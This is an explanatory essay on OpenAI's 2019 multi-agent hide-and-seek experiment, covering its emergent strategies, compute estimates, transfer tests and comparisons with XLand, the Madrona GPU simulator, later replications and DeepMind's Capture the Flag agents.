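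Teammates did make a difference when there were no walls. A single box can close a doorway, but in an open arena the hiders have to build the whole shelter out of boxes within 96 timesteps, which may be too much for one hider. Baker and colleagues mention that in some of the less varied settings the hiders learned simpler strategies, such as running away with a box as a movable shield. If a lone hider did this, it would not build a closed shelter, so the seeker would have nothing to climb into and no reason to learn to use ramps, and the sequence of strategies would stop early.

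According to Baker and colleagues, the stages emerge fairly reliably as long as the training games vary, and fewer emerge when the games vary less. OpenAI similarly found in Dota 2 that more varied training games made the agents harder to beat. But removing the random walls in hide-and-seek both makes the layouts less varied and takes away the corners and doorways that make shelters easy for hiders to build. Either change could explain the drop from six stages to four. Measuring the effect of variety alone would require comparing random walls that differ between games with walls that stay in the same place.

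To examine the role of competition, the researchers compared self-play with a method in which an agent has no opponent and is rewarded only for reaching situations it has rarely been in before. In one version, a situation was defined only by the positions of the boxes, which directly encouraged the agent to move them. In another, it included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. OpenAI reports that the agents rewarded for novelty pushed objects around with no apparent purpose, and that their behaviour with the objects became less interesting as the description of the situation became more detailed.

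This is good evidence that curiosity of this kind wouldn't have produced shelters. It is less clear that an improving opponent was necessary, because the curious agents also lacked the goal of staying hidden. Hiders with that goal might well learn to build shelters against a seeker that always follows the same chasing rule. The later stages clearly need opponents that adapt, because hiders have no reason to lock ramps until a seeker starts using them.

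Baker and colleagues found that less obvious decisions about the game also mattered. Changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or giving each agent its own locks instead of locks that belonged to the team, could greatly increase the number of games the agents needed to learn. The researchers did not tell the agents to build shelters, but they adjusted the game until the agents could learn to build them.

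### How much experience it took

The standard setup, with a network of 1.6 million parameters, took 132.3 million games (31.7 billion timesteps) and 34 hours to reach the fourth stage, ramp defence. The approximate game counts for the separate stages add up to only 110 million, so the two totals presumably come from different runs or different ways of deciding when a stage has begun.

Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, quotes Baker as saying that the nearly 500 million games took five days, with about 4,000 running in parallel. This is consistent with the system's speed in the first 34 hours, when it played about 1,080 games per second. At that rate, 458 million games take 4.9 days.

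The standard batch in hide-and-seek contained 64,000 stretches of play, each ten timesteps long. Larger batches greatly reduced the time agents took to reach ramp defence, and from 32,000 stretches upwards, batch size hardly affected the number of games needed. In OpenAI Five's early training on Dota 2, by contrast, an eightfold increase in batch size roughly tripled the compute needed to reach a given level of skill.

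Baker and colleagues report that training never converged with batches of 8,000 and 16,000. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that these runs failed to reach ramp defence in the number of games allowed, so they might have got there eventually. Either way, a laboratory with a few machines and small batches could have run this experiment for days and concluded that hide-and-seek leads only to chasing and simple shelters.

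OpenAI Five's network had 159 million parameters, about a hundred times as many as the hide-and-seek network. If its 45,000 years of Dota 2 consisted of 45-minute games, it played about 500 million of them, roughly as many as the hide-and-seek agents did. But a game of Dota 2 has about 20,000 timesteps, while a game of hide-and-seek has 240. In total, OpenAI Five trained on about 10 trillion timesteps, again about a hundred times the 110 billion needed for all six stages of hide-and-seek. The two projects therefore used a similar amount of experience per parameter, close to 70,000 timesteps. No known rule explains this similarity, and Rerun succeeded with far less experience.

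Baker and colleagues don't give a figure in petaflop/s-days, but a rough estimate is possible. Assume that there were four agents in an average game, that training used each agent's experience once, and that it took six operations per parameter for every timestep, which is a common rule of thumb for simple networks. Then reaching ramp defence took

$$31.7\times10^{9}\times 4\times 1.6\times10^{6}\times 6\approx 1.2\times10^{18}\ \text{operations},$$

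or about 0.014 petaflop/s-days. This is certainly too low. Attention applies the same parameters to every object in turn, and PPO normally uses each piece of experience more than once. Even if the true figure is a hundred times higher, ramp defence took about 1.4 petaflop/s-days and all six stages took about 5, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five. Like OpenAI's figure, the estimate leaves out the cost of running the games and choosing the actions.

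Hide-and-seek, then, took little computation. The agents still needed an enormous number of games for what they learned, and Baker and colleagues think this is because the reward isn't directly connected to the behaviour that eventually earns it. The agents also started with no knowledge. *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a one-against-one version of the game, agents built on a pretrained model made shelters by the fourth round of practice and used ramps by the tenth.

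### Is it tool use, and is it open-ended?

The seekers' use of ramps is the best reason to call this tool use. A seeker finds a ramp, drags it to a wall blocking its way, and climbs it to get something on the other side. Most people would call that tool use if an animal did it, and no part of the reward refers to ramps. Danny Lange, who led AI at the game company Unity and had no part in the project, told Quanta Magazine that he was impressed and wondered whether such agents might one day invent a ladder.

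The agents discovered when and where to use the objects they were given. There were only a few kinds of object, each well suited to some purpose in the game. The ramps came ready-made, and the actions for grabbing and locking were also built in. Quanta Magazine attributes to Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, the view that the agents taught themselves to make their own tools. This goes too far, although the agents did put boxes together into shelters, which is construction of a sort.

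Hide-and-seek adds to the Dota 2 result because its designers rewarded only visibility, and two of the six stages surprised them. OpenAI Five's shaped rewards, by contrast, may have taught it what its designers considered good play. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, doubted that the hide-and-seek result was useful. He saw no groundbreaking methods in it and asked whether it should surprise anyone after Dota 2 and StarCraft. He was right about the methods, since OpenAI used an algorithm it already had.

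Baker and colleagues describe the strategy space of this environment as "inherently bounded" and don't expect more than six stages unless someone changes the game. Once the hiders have locked every ramp and box, the seekers have nothing left to move. The researchers hope the same process would continue for much longer in a richer world, and they call hide-and-seek a proof of concept. Six stages in one small arena are encouraging but can't show how the process would scale. The wait for a new strategy also grew from 10 million games for ramp defence to about 270 million for box surfing, and if richer worlds require longer chains of actions, later discoveries could take much more training.

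Marc Toussaint, then at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether this kind of work aims to copy evolution, which fits a creature to one niche, or the ability of people and other animals to solve new problems. Half a billion games in the same kind of arena look more like evolution. Baker himself considered the agents very far from anything intelligent. Watching them play hide-and-seek can't settle Toussaint's question, so the researchers also gave them new tasks with the same objects, with mixed results.

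## Whether hide-and-seek skills carried over to other tasks

In hide-and-seek, an agent's average reward can't show how much it has learned, because its opponents are learning too. A rating such as TrueSkill can show that a new version beats older ones, but OpenAI points out that it can't show whether the new version found a new strategy or got better at an old one. How far boxes move isn't a reliable measure of learning either, because an agent that pushes them at random also moves them.

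Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents new tasks and measured how well and how quickly the agents learned them. An agent that had learned something general about moving boxes or remembering places should have a head start.

### Five tests

The tests used the same inputs, actions and kinds of objects as hide-and-seek, but the agent was alone. The researchers compared three starting networks: one that had played hide-and-seek, one pretrained on curiosity rewards (given for reaching situations it had rarely been in), and one with random parameters.

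| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes move left or right behind a wall, then predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity pretraining |
| Lock and return | Find the one box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get in and out of rooms without doors | Slightly better than both baselines |
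| Building from a blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Building a shelter | Enclose a fixed cylinder, using three long boxes and five cubes | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slightly slower |

In the last four tests, the researchers replaced the network's final layers with randomly initialized ones and trained the agent on the new task by reinforcement learning. In the object counting test, the agent couldn't move, and the researchers froze its network and trained only a small classifier on the LSTM's hidden state. This test measures what the network already keeps in memory. Its baseline was a frozen network with random parameters.

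Each result comes from only three training runs with different random seeds, and the differences are small, so more runs could easily change the ranking on any one test. The lack of a large advantage is more certain. It is most surprising on the shelter task, because the hiders had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games and still learned the task no faster than a network that had never been trained with boxes.

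In hide-and-seek, a hider builds a shelter around itself, often against a wall and with a teammate's help. In the test, the agent had to build a shelter around something else, and no seekers were looking for it.

### Did later stages help?

Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on agents from each of the six stages of hide-and-seek. If the stages were steps towards general ability, agents from later stages should have done better on every test. In lock and return, performance improved by about 20% from the first stage to the sixth, which suggests that the agents got better at remembering where they had been. Performance on the two building tests was unrelated to the stage. The ability to count hidden boxes appeared during training and then faded.

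Self-play has no mechanism to preserve an ability that has stopped helping the agent win, which could explain why the skills faded. For example, tracking boxes behind a wall may matter a lot while shelters are half open and less once every box is locked, though this is a guess.

In a different kind of test, trained agents played hide-and-seek with more hiders, ramps and boxes, without further training. These games were close to the training conditions. The agents had already played with varying numbers of teammates and objects, and their attention layer can process any number of them. The goal, the physics and the useful strategies were also unchanged. Coping with an extra ramp shows useful robustness, but it is a much weaker test of general skill than pursuing a new goal.

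### The comparison with curiosity

The curiosity baseline's results depend heavily on what counts as a new situation. In count-based exploration, the agent counts its visits to each situation and earns a reward of 1/√N for the Nth visit. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

If the count covers only the position of one box on a 10-by-10 grid, there are 100 possible situations, and the agent has to move the box to reach new ones. With two boxes there are 10,000, and if each box can also face in eight directions there are 640,000. If the count also includes speeds and the positions of other agents, almost every situation is new whatever the agent does, so the reward barely favors one action over another.

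This would explain why the curious agents did less with objects as the count covered more. Adding the boxes' rotation and speed to their positions already reduced movement substantially. Baker and colleagues also tried random network distillation, a method designed for complicated observations. It trains one network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random parameters. The reward is the size of the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar observations. With the full observations, this method did slightly better than counting.

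The researchers concluded that count-based curiosity needs a person to pick out the features that matter, and that self-play doesn't. The first claim is well supported, but the second is slightly overstated, since they also had to adjust the rules and objects of hide-and-seek before the agents could learn all six stages. Although the curious agents' behaviour looked aimless, their pretraining prepared them better for counting boxes than self-play did. Their reward depended on where the boxes were, which would have encouraged them to keep track of the boxes.

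### Entangled skills

Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were "entangled", and therefore hard to reuse. OpenAI argues that the agents could clearly move objects precisely, since they did so when building shelters, but couldn't apply this ability elsewhere after a small amount of training. In a hider's network, the ability to place a box may be tied to the circumstances in which hiders normally do this, such as when seekers are about to start moving, and may not appear without them.

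The researchers also distinguish between reusing features, which are the network's internal descriptions of what it observes (such as where the boxes are), and reusing skills, which are ways of acting. They conjecture that where hide-and-seek pretraining helped, it helped through reused features, and that the other tests needed reused skills.

*Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (2019) provides independent evidence that games of this kind can teach useful features. Agents in the study learned from images by playing "cache", a variant of hide-and-seek in which one agent hides an object and another looks for it. Their networks learned visual features useful for other tasks, and a memory that kept track of objects after they went out of sight.

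The five tests fit the conjecture less well. Object counting depends entirely on features, because the network is frozen, yet it is one of the two tests in which hide-and-seek pretraining did not come out ahead. Pretraining did come out ahead in building from a blueprint, which needs precise handling of boxes. The researchers didn't examine the networks to see whether the skills were entangled.

The fine-tuning method could also be the cause. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied agents that already knew the later part of a task but not the beginning. While such an agent practises the beginning, the training updates overwrite what it knew about the later part before it gets there.

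One of Wołczyk and colleagues' tasks required a simulated robot arm to do four jobs in a row, and the pretrained network could already do the last two. Ordinary fine-tuning performed almost the same as training from scratch, much as in the shelter test. The researchers then stored situations from the earlier training and penalised the network for changing its behaviour in them, and the arm completed all four jobs 80% of the time. In the dungeon game NetHack, a related method raised the best score for a neural network from 5,000 points to over 10,000, while ordinary fine-tuning made the agent worse.

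Something similar could easily have happened to the hiders. With random final layers, the agent would have acted almost at random at first and would seldom have encountered a nearly finished shelter. Training on this experience could have damaged whatever the deeper layers had learned about finishing one. Baker and colleagues didn't test a method that protects old skills, so we can't tell from their results whether a skill was impossible to reuse or whether fine-tuning erased it. Forgetting can't explain the counting result, however, because the network didn't change during that test.

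Long training may also have made the network worse at learning anything new. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this plasticity loss and finds it in many network designs trained with the family of methods that includes PPO. A network with plasticity loss that is trained on one task and then another does worse on the second than a network trained only on the second. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) gives a simple example from an Atari game, in which a network took longer to learn each new problem in a series of related prediction problems unless the researchers reset its parameters.

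The slower learning in the shelter test is consistent with a general loss of the ability to learn, but the other results aren't. Such a loss should have slowed learning in the other tests too, but the pretrained agents did better in three of them. It should also have made agents from late stages worse at building than agents from early stages, but Baker and colleagues found no such trend.

### Learning many tasks instead of one

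Perhaps the training was too narrow. An agent that only ever has one goal gains nothing from keeping the ability to place a box separate from the reason for placing it, so narrow training could explain why the two became entangled. OpenAI expected more varied environments to produce skills that transfer better.

Self-play doesn't have to produce narrow skills. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI project in which two simulated robot arms, Alice and Bob, play a game. Alice moves objects around on a table, and Bob has to reproduce the arrangement from the same starting position. Alice earns a reward when Bob fails, so she learns to make harder and harder arrangements. Every arrangement is possible because Alice has just made it, and when Bob fails, he also learns by imitating what she did.

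Alice and Bob were opponents trained with PPO, like the hiders and seekers. But Bob received a different goal each time as one of its inputs, so it had to learn to move objects to meet whatever goal it was given. Bob then handled tasks it had not been trained on, including stacking blocks and setting a table. Some of the comparison agents were trained directly on a mixture of the block tests and failed completely.

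Training on varied tasks can help skills carry over even without an opponent. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with PPO on tens of millions of randomly generated puzzles in a two-dimensional physics simulator. In every puzzle, the agent uses motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Without further training, it solved most of the small hand-designed puzzles and some of the medium ones, but its results on the largest improved only slowly and unevenly as it trained on the random puzzles. When fine-tuned on hard puzzles, it generally learned them much faster than an agent trained from scratch, and it solved some on which training from scratch made no progress.

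### XLand

The closest later counterpart to hide-and-seek is XLand, which DeepMind built to train agents on a huge range of games in a simulated 3D world. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes these games as combinations of simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Each game has two or three players, whose goals may conflict or agree. The landscape changes from game to game, and each player sees only its own view and goal.

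Hide-and-seek is easy to express in these terms because one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's is to stay out of sight. DeepMind kept this game out of training, but the agents could still play it. As a seeker, the final agent followed its opponent closely. As a hider, it moved away from the opponent and often went up a ramp to the far side of a platform. Training did include games in which one player had to see another whose goal was something else, so the seeker's goal was already familiar. Stooke and colleagues don't report any hiders building shelters.

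They also fine-tuned the agent on a selection of hand-designed tasks for 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes, without adjusting any settings. The percentages below are relative to 900 points, the most any agent could conceivably score.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
| Pretrained in XLand, no further training | 39% |
| Pretrained in XLand, then trained for 100 million steps | 77% |

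This benefit is far larger than the one from hide-and-seek pretraining. In most of the tasks, the agent trained from scratch earned nothing. However, the comparison stops after half an hour, and an agent trained from scratch might catch up later.

Each agent in XLand's final generation trained for about 200 billion steps. That takes about 46 days at the reported speed of 50,000 steps per second on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, and a whole population of agents trained in parallel. All six stages of hide-and-seek took about 110 billion timesteps, most of them with several agents learning at once, so the XLand agents didn't have vastly more experience. Variety therefore looks like a better explanation than quantity, although the two projects also used different networks and learning algorithms.

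One experiment bears directly on whether an agent's abilities are entangled with its goal. Stooke and colleagues changed the agent's goal partway through each of 500 games, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost as well with the new goal as an agent whose memory they had reset at that moment. Its abilities were evidently not tied to its original goal, at least in these simple games, where the other players stood still.

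Most randomly generated games are too easy or too hard to learn from, so DeepMind's system tried out each proposed game and kept it only if the agent rarely scored highly but reliably beat random play. Without this selection, performance on the harder part of the test set fell by about 65%. Early agents also earned rewards for alternately achieving and undoing a goal, which encouraged them to change things in the world. In hide-and-seek, improving opponents had provided suitable difficulty, but in XLand the system also had to search for suitable games.

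The final agent scored at least some points in every test game that a person could solve, though this required only one rewarded timestep out of 900. It used tools inconsistently. In one game that had no ramp and never occurred in training, the agent threw objects about until a slab landed against a ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may be what the agent does when nothing else works. The agent failed when it needed several ramps, and it fell in when it had to bridge a chasm. It also failed to lead another player to a particular spot, but learned to do so in 30 minutes of fine-tuning.

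XLand agents also played a version of the game Chicken, in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. As training went on, they cooperated more with copies of themselves, but they tended to dominate much earlier versions. The researchers suggest that cooperation needs a capable partner, though the agents may also have cooperated with copies because a copy is the easiest partner to predict.

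*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's next system, whose agent has a large memory and adapts over a few attempts without changing its parameters, so there is no fine-tuning to erase what it has learned. The system also added rules about what happens when objects meet, so the agent may have to experiment to find out how a task works. Some tasks also call for tools or a division of labour.

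Training on many tasks takes so many resources that much earlier research was limited to simple or very small sets of tasks, according to *XLand-100B* (2024). XLand-MiniGrid, a single-agent, grid-based imitation of XLand, comes with four collections of a million tasks each. Thousands of its games can run at once on one GPU, according to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

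Researchers have tried a more direct remedy for entangled skills, which is to keep them separate from the start. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) represents each skill as a small program that defines its reward and can build on other skills. On 20 targets set for the study, such as picking up an object that the agent first has to make, the median success rate was 79%, compared with 30% and 2% for two other methods. Those methods also differed in how they chose what to practise, so the gain may not come from keeping skills separate.

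All these successes are within a single simulator, where the controls and physics stay the same. Moving between separately made video games is harder. DeepMind's SIMA 2, which can act in several such 3D worlds, relies on Gemini, a large pretrained model. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, games researcher Julian Togelius calls SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system to play multiple games hadn't succeeded.

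## Hide-and-seek repeated with faster simulators and pretrained models

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents played nearly 500 million games before the last of their six strategies appeared. Later projects have cut the computing needed for such a run. Faster simulators reduce the computing per game, and better training methods and pretrained models let agents learn in fewer games.

### Why the original simulator was slow

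In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) presented Madrona, an engine for building games that run entirely on a GPU. They rebuilt hide-and-seek in it, with three hiders and two seekers, and compared several ways of running the game on one desktop computer. The computer had a CPU that could run 32 threads (streams of instructions) at once and an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU.

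| Version | Chip | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's released simulator | CPU | 6,900 |
| Madrona, each game run separately | CPU | 160,000 |
| Madrona, each game run separately | GPU | 45,000 |
| Madrona, all games run as one batch | GPU | 1,900,000 |

Rewriting the game made it 23 times faster on the same CPU. OpenAI's simulator used a fast physics engine, but it spent most of its time running the code for the rules and the agents' observations, which was written in Python, a slow language.

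Simply moving hide-and-seek to a GPU, with each thread running a separate game, made it slower than on the CPU and used 1.9% of the GPU's computing capacity. A GPU runs tens of thousands of threads in groups of 32, and a group is efficient only when its threads do the same thing to neighbouring data. When each thread runs its own game, one may be checking for a collision while the next is working out what a hider can see, so the GPU has to run them in turn.

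Madrona avoids this by storing objects of the same kind from every game in one table. The boxes and walls of about 32,000 games share one table, and the agents share another. The GPU then performs one operation at a time on all the games. It moves every object, then finds every pair that might collide, works out the collisions, and calculates what each agent can see. Neighbouring threads do the same work on neighbouring rows. Advancing 16,384 games by one step takes 7.9 milliseconds. The observations are already in the GPU's memory, so the neural network can read them without copying them.

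The drawback of Madrona is that someone has to rewrite the game to use it. This is manageable for hide-and-seek, which has few rules and simple shapes. It would be far harder for a large commercial game such as Dota 2, so Madrona isn't an easy way to make OpenAI Five cheaper.

### What the extra speed is worth

Baker and colleagues needed 31.7 billion steps and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, the fourth of the six stages. Their cluster therefore processed about 259,000 steps per second. Matching that rate with OpenAI's simulator would take about 38 desktop CPUs like the one in the Madrona tests. At Madrona's top speed, one GPU would run the same number of steps in 4.6 hours.

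The two step counts are comparable. OpenAI's figure equals 132.3 million games times 240 timesteps, so it counts each timestep once, however many agents are playing. Madrona's figure also counts each timestep once, and its games are the same length. Each step is probably slightly more work in Madrona's games, which have five players, than in OpenAI's, which had between two and six.

But the 4.6 hours cover only the simulation, whereas OpenAI's 34 hours also included choosing actions and updating the network. In preliminary tests with a full training program, Shacklett and colleagues found that simulation took 54% of the time. At that rate, reaching ramp defence would take about 8.6 hours on one GPU. They project that the 115 billion steps needed to get through all the stages would take about a day and a half.

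They also project that shelters and ramp use would appear in under four hours, compared with 40 days using OpenAI's simulator on the desktop CPU. Both figures seem to exclude learning time, because simulating 100 million games would take 3.5 hours even at Madrona's top speed. With learning included, six or seven hours is more realistic.

Shacklett and colleagues don't report a full training run, so it isn't certain that all six stages would appear in their version. Shelters and ramps need only solid objects that agents can move and climb, but box surfing, the fifth stage, depended on a quirk in how OpenAI's simulator handled movement. Madrona uses different physics code, which could lack this quirk or have others that agents would learn to exploit.

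Further improvements to the simulator would also bring diminishing gains. If simulation takes 54% of training time, even an infinitely fast simulator would only about double the speed of training. The same limit applies to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Madrona's version ran about 4,100 times as fast as the standard one in the benchmark, but Shacklett reports in *Madrona v0.1* that training became 60 times faster, falling from over an hour to under a minute.

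The limit is tighter for large teams, because every player needs its own decision at each step. Stanford's *High-Throughput World Simulation for Agent Training* (2025), a lecture on Madrona and its uses, breaks down the training time for a game between two teams of six. Simulation took 22%, choosing actions 34%, and updating the network 41%. But simulation took 62% in an obstacle-course game with a small network.

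A GPU simulator reaches its top speed only when it runs thousands of games at once, and not every learner benefits from that much experience between updates. According to the Stanford lecture, larger batches stopped making Overcooked agents learn more efficiently well before the simulator reached its top speed. Hide-and-seek is a better fit because OpenAI's standard batch contained 64,000 stretches of ten timesteps, and smaller batches sometimes failed. Running 32,000 games for 20 steps each produces that many stretches, even counting only one player per game.

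### A small replication with flying agents

In *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) tried to reproduce OpenAI's strategies with far fewer resources. They built their game with a toolkit for the Unity game engine and used flying drones as the agents. One or two hiders played against up to four seekers in a space with walls, doorways and windows. The hiders could drag up to four panels into the openings and lock them there. The hiders learned with PPO, and the seekers with MA-POCA, an algorithm for groups that share a reward.

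The seekers learned to find and chase hiders after 1.6 million steps, and the hiders began closing off rooms after 2.3 million. These behaviors match the first two of OpenAI's six stages. Kamal and colleagues left out ramps because a drone can fly over a wall. They count the seekers' flights through open windows as a form of ramp use, although the seekers used no tool. Without ramps, the later stages couldn't appear in anything like their original form.

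The hiders also got much more help than OpenAI's. They earned a reward for closing a door or window, and they practised on four levels of increasing difficulty. When Kamal and colleagues trained hiders without these levels for 3.3 million steps, the hiders learned only to run away. The result shows that suitable rewards and graded levels can teach shelter building with little compute, but it provides little evidence about whether competition alone would lead to it.

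Kamal and colleagues also understate how much less training their agents needed. They compare their 2.3 million steps with OpenAI's 25 million and conclude that shelters appeared 22.7 million steps earlier. But OpenAI's figure was 25 million games, or 6 billion steps, which is about 2,600 times as many as theirs. Most of that difference probably comes from their easier task. They also describe their batch size of 3,072 steps as about a twentieth of OpenAI's, but OpenAI's 64,000 stretches contained 640,000 steps, over 200 times as many.

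The competition between the teams seems to have stopped producing new strategies once the hiders could make shelters. The seekers' reward fell sharply when they trained against hiders that could close off rooms, and Kamal and colleagues don't describe any new strategy in response. They report that some seekers passed through walls after being hit at high speed, so OpenAI's simulator evidently wasn't the only one with exploitable physics.

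### Starting games in the middle

Self-play gives agents opponents of suitable strength, but every game starts from the beginning, so agents may rarely reach the situations they most need to practise. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023), Chen, Xu and colleagues had agents start many of their games partway through, in situations that had come up before.

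They explain the benefit with a repeated version of rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 gets a reward only by winning *n* rounds in a row, and the game ends at the first draw or loss. With random play, the chance of getting the reward is 1 in 3^n, which is 1 in 59,049 for ten rounds. If the game starts at the last round, random play gets the reward one time in three. Once the players have learned what the last round is worth, they can learn the value of the one before it, and so on back to the first. The experience needed then grows in proportion to *n* instead of 3^n.

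A seeker learning to use a ramp has a similar problem, because it gains nothing until it gets over the wall. If the game starts with the seeker and the ramp already beside the wall, the seeker needs much less luck to succeed.

To choose starting situations, the system stores up to 10,000 varied ones from earlier games and gives each situation *s* a weight:

$$w(s)=\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V_{\text{new}}(s)-V_{\text{old}}(s)\right]\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}\left[V_{\text{new}}(s)\right]$$

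V stands for estimates of how good the situation is for one side. Hide-and-seek used six, from three value functions for each team. The first term is large when the average estimate has changed a lot since the last check, and the second is large when the estimates disagree. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms and was 1 in hide-and-seek. If the average rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the variance is 0.04, the weight is 0.3² + 0.04 = 0.13. The agents rarely practise a situation whose estimates agree and have stopped changing, because its weight is near 0.

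The system started 70% of games from a stored situation, chosen with probability proportional to its weight, and started the rest normally. In a separate chasing game, agents did poorly when every game started from a stored situation, apparently because they explored too little.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on a simplified hide-and-seek with two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp and a single room with one door. Games lasted 80 steps, and every agent received the positions of all objects and other agents, even those behind walls. With this method, agents went through the game's four stages, from chasing to ramp defence, with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed. While hiders were learning to block the door, the method mostly started games with them already inside the room. When ramp use was the next skill to learn, it tended to place the seeker close to the walls.

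Halving the experience needed is useful, but it is much less than the exponential reduction in the rock-paper-scissors example. Self-play had already solved this small game, so it must have reached the rare situations often enough to learn from them. The reduction might be larger in the full game, where box surfing takes a longer chain of actions, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen situation. OpenAI had applied a similar idea by hand in Dota 2 when it randomised Roshan's health.

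### A player that already knows what ramps are for

The agents in *AgentGarten*, from October 2026, started with far more knowledge. Each was a copy of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. It received no coordinates, only first-person images that a video model generated from the simulator's geometry, and it acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, the hider and the seeker each reviewed what they had seen and done, and added lessons to a written "playbook" for the next round. They had no reward to maximise through millions of small updates.

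The hider and seeker both started with empty playbooks. Within four rounds (20 games), the hider was moving panels to block an entrance. Within ten rounds (50 games), the seeker was carrying a ramp to an inner wall and climbing over. In one game the seeker's jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again. *AgentGarten* doesn't report ramp defence or box surfing.

*AgentGarten* warns against reading the comparison with OpenAI's agents as a ratio of efficiency, although dividing OpenAI's 25 million games for shelters and 100 million for ramps by 20 and 50 would give a speedup of more than a million. OpenAI's agents began with random parameters and had to learn even that moving was useful, while GPT-6 Astra had learned about walls, ramps and hiding from an enormous amount of data before its first game. Its training data may well have included accounts of the 2019 experiment, shelters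 and ramps included.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, cost $400 million, which gives an idea of what such training costs. Only part of such a cost should be attributed to hide-and-seek, since the model has many other uses. A pretrained model also needs far more computing for each decision than OpenAI's small hide-and-seek network.

The game was also different, with one hider preparing the scene before handing over to one seeker, so the two never acted at the same time and neither had a teammate. The lack of teammates matters less for tool use, because OpenAI's agents also went through all six stages in one-against-one games. But without them, the experiment couldn't show whether hiders would divide the work or adjust to each other.

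Two other worlds in *AgentGarten* did need cooperation, with a separate agent controlling each participant. Two cars had to swap ends of a bridge wide enough for only one, and their time fell from 71 seconds to 41 over four rounds. Two dogs had to herd four sheep into a pen, and got three in during the first round and all four in each later round. New agents could read the playbooks from earlier rounds, so a pair could settle in writing who should give way, which OpenAI's hiders could not do. With only one game per round and no comparison with agents that had no playbook, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the playbooks.

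### Where the cost of the 2019 run came from

Slow simulation added avoidable computing time. Simulating all 115 billion steps would take more than six months with OpenAI's simulator on the desktop CPU, and about 17 hours with Madrona on the GPU. Faster code accounts for more of this difference than the GPU does. Neither changes the number of games needed to train the agents.

The agents probably needed most of those games because they started without prior knowledge. *AgentGarten* is the best evidence for this, but it can't show how much prior knowledge contributed, because its agents also differed from OpenAI's in how they acted and learned. Choosing better starting situations only halved the experience needed in a simple version of the game. Prior knowledge also makes simulator speed much less important. *AgentGarten*'s images arrive at about 36 frames per second, which is far too slow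 for a learner that needs billions of steps but fast enough for one that needs 50 games.

For agents trained from scratch, most of the remaining computation goes to running and updating the networks, and it grows with the number of players. Pretrained agents need much less practice but must run a far larger network for every decision.

None of these projects tested whether hiders could work with a teammate from a different training run, but Madrona has made such a test practical. At a day and a half per run, one GPU could train ten separate teams in about two weeks.

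## Capture the Flag, Honor of Kings and simulated football

In 2018, nine months before OpenAI Five beat OG, DeepMind was training Capture the Flag agents with teammates other than copies of themselves. Tencent later trained a team for Honor of Kings, a game much like Dota 2, and another group trained one for simulated football. Each system left out some part of OpenAI's method, so together they help show which parts a team game needs.

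### Capture the Flag from pixels

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used a Capture the Flag mode of the 1999 shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each have a base with a flag. A player scores by touching the enemy flag, carrying it home and touching its own flag there. A player tagged by an opponent's gadget drops any flag it is carrying and returns to its base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. A team can't score while its own flag is missing, so one player has a reason to defend or recover it while the other attacks.

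Each agent saw only its own view of the game, at 84 by 84 pixels. Fifteen times a second, it chose one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. The agents couldn't send each other messages and, unlike OpenAI Five's heroes, didn't receive their teammates' positions. The maps were randomly generated, either as indoor mazes or as hilly outdoor landscapes.

DeepMind trained 30 agents at once. For each game, the system picked one agent at random and then three others, favouring those of similar strength. It was about seven times as likely to pick an agent that the first agent beat half the time as one that the first agent beat five times in six. The four players were always different agents, although some were closely related because weak agents copied strong ones.

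The copying also tuned the rewards. An agent could earn rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, being tagged or having a teammate score. Each agent had its own weights for these events, which started at random values. From time to time the system compared two agents. If one seemed clearly weaker, it copied the other's network, learning settings and reward weights, and the system then changed some of the settings and reward weights by 20%. Each agent learned to maximise its own rewards, while the copying favoured reward weights that led to wins. During training, the weight for picking up a flag fell, while the weights for tagging opponents and for letting them score doubled.

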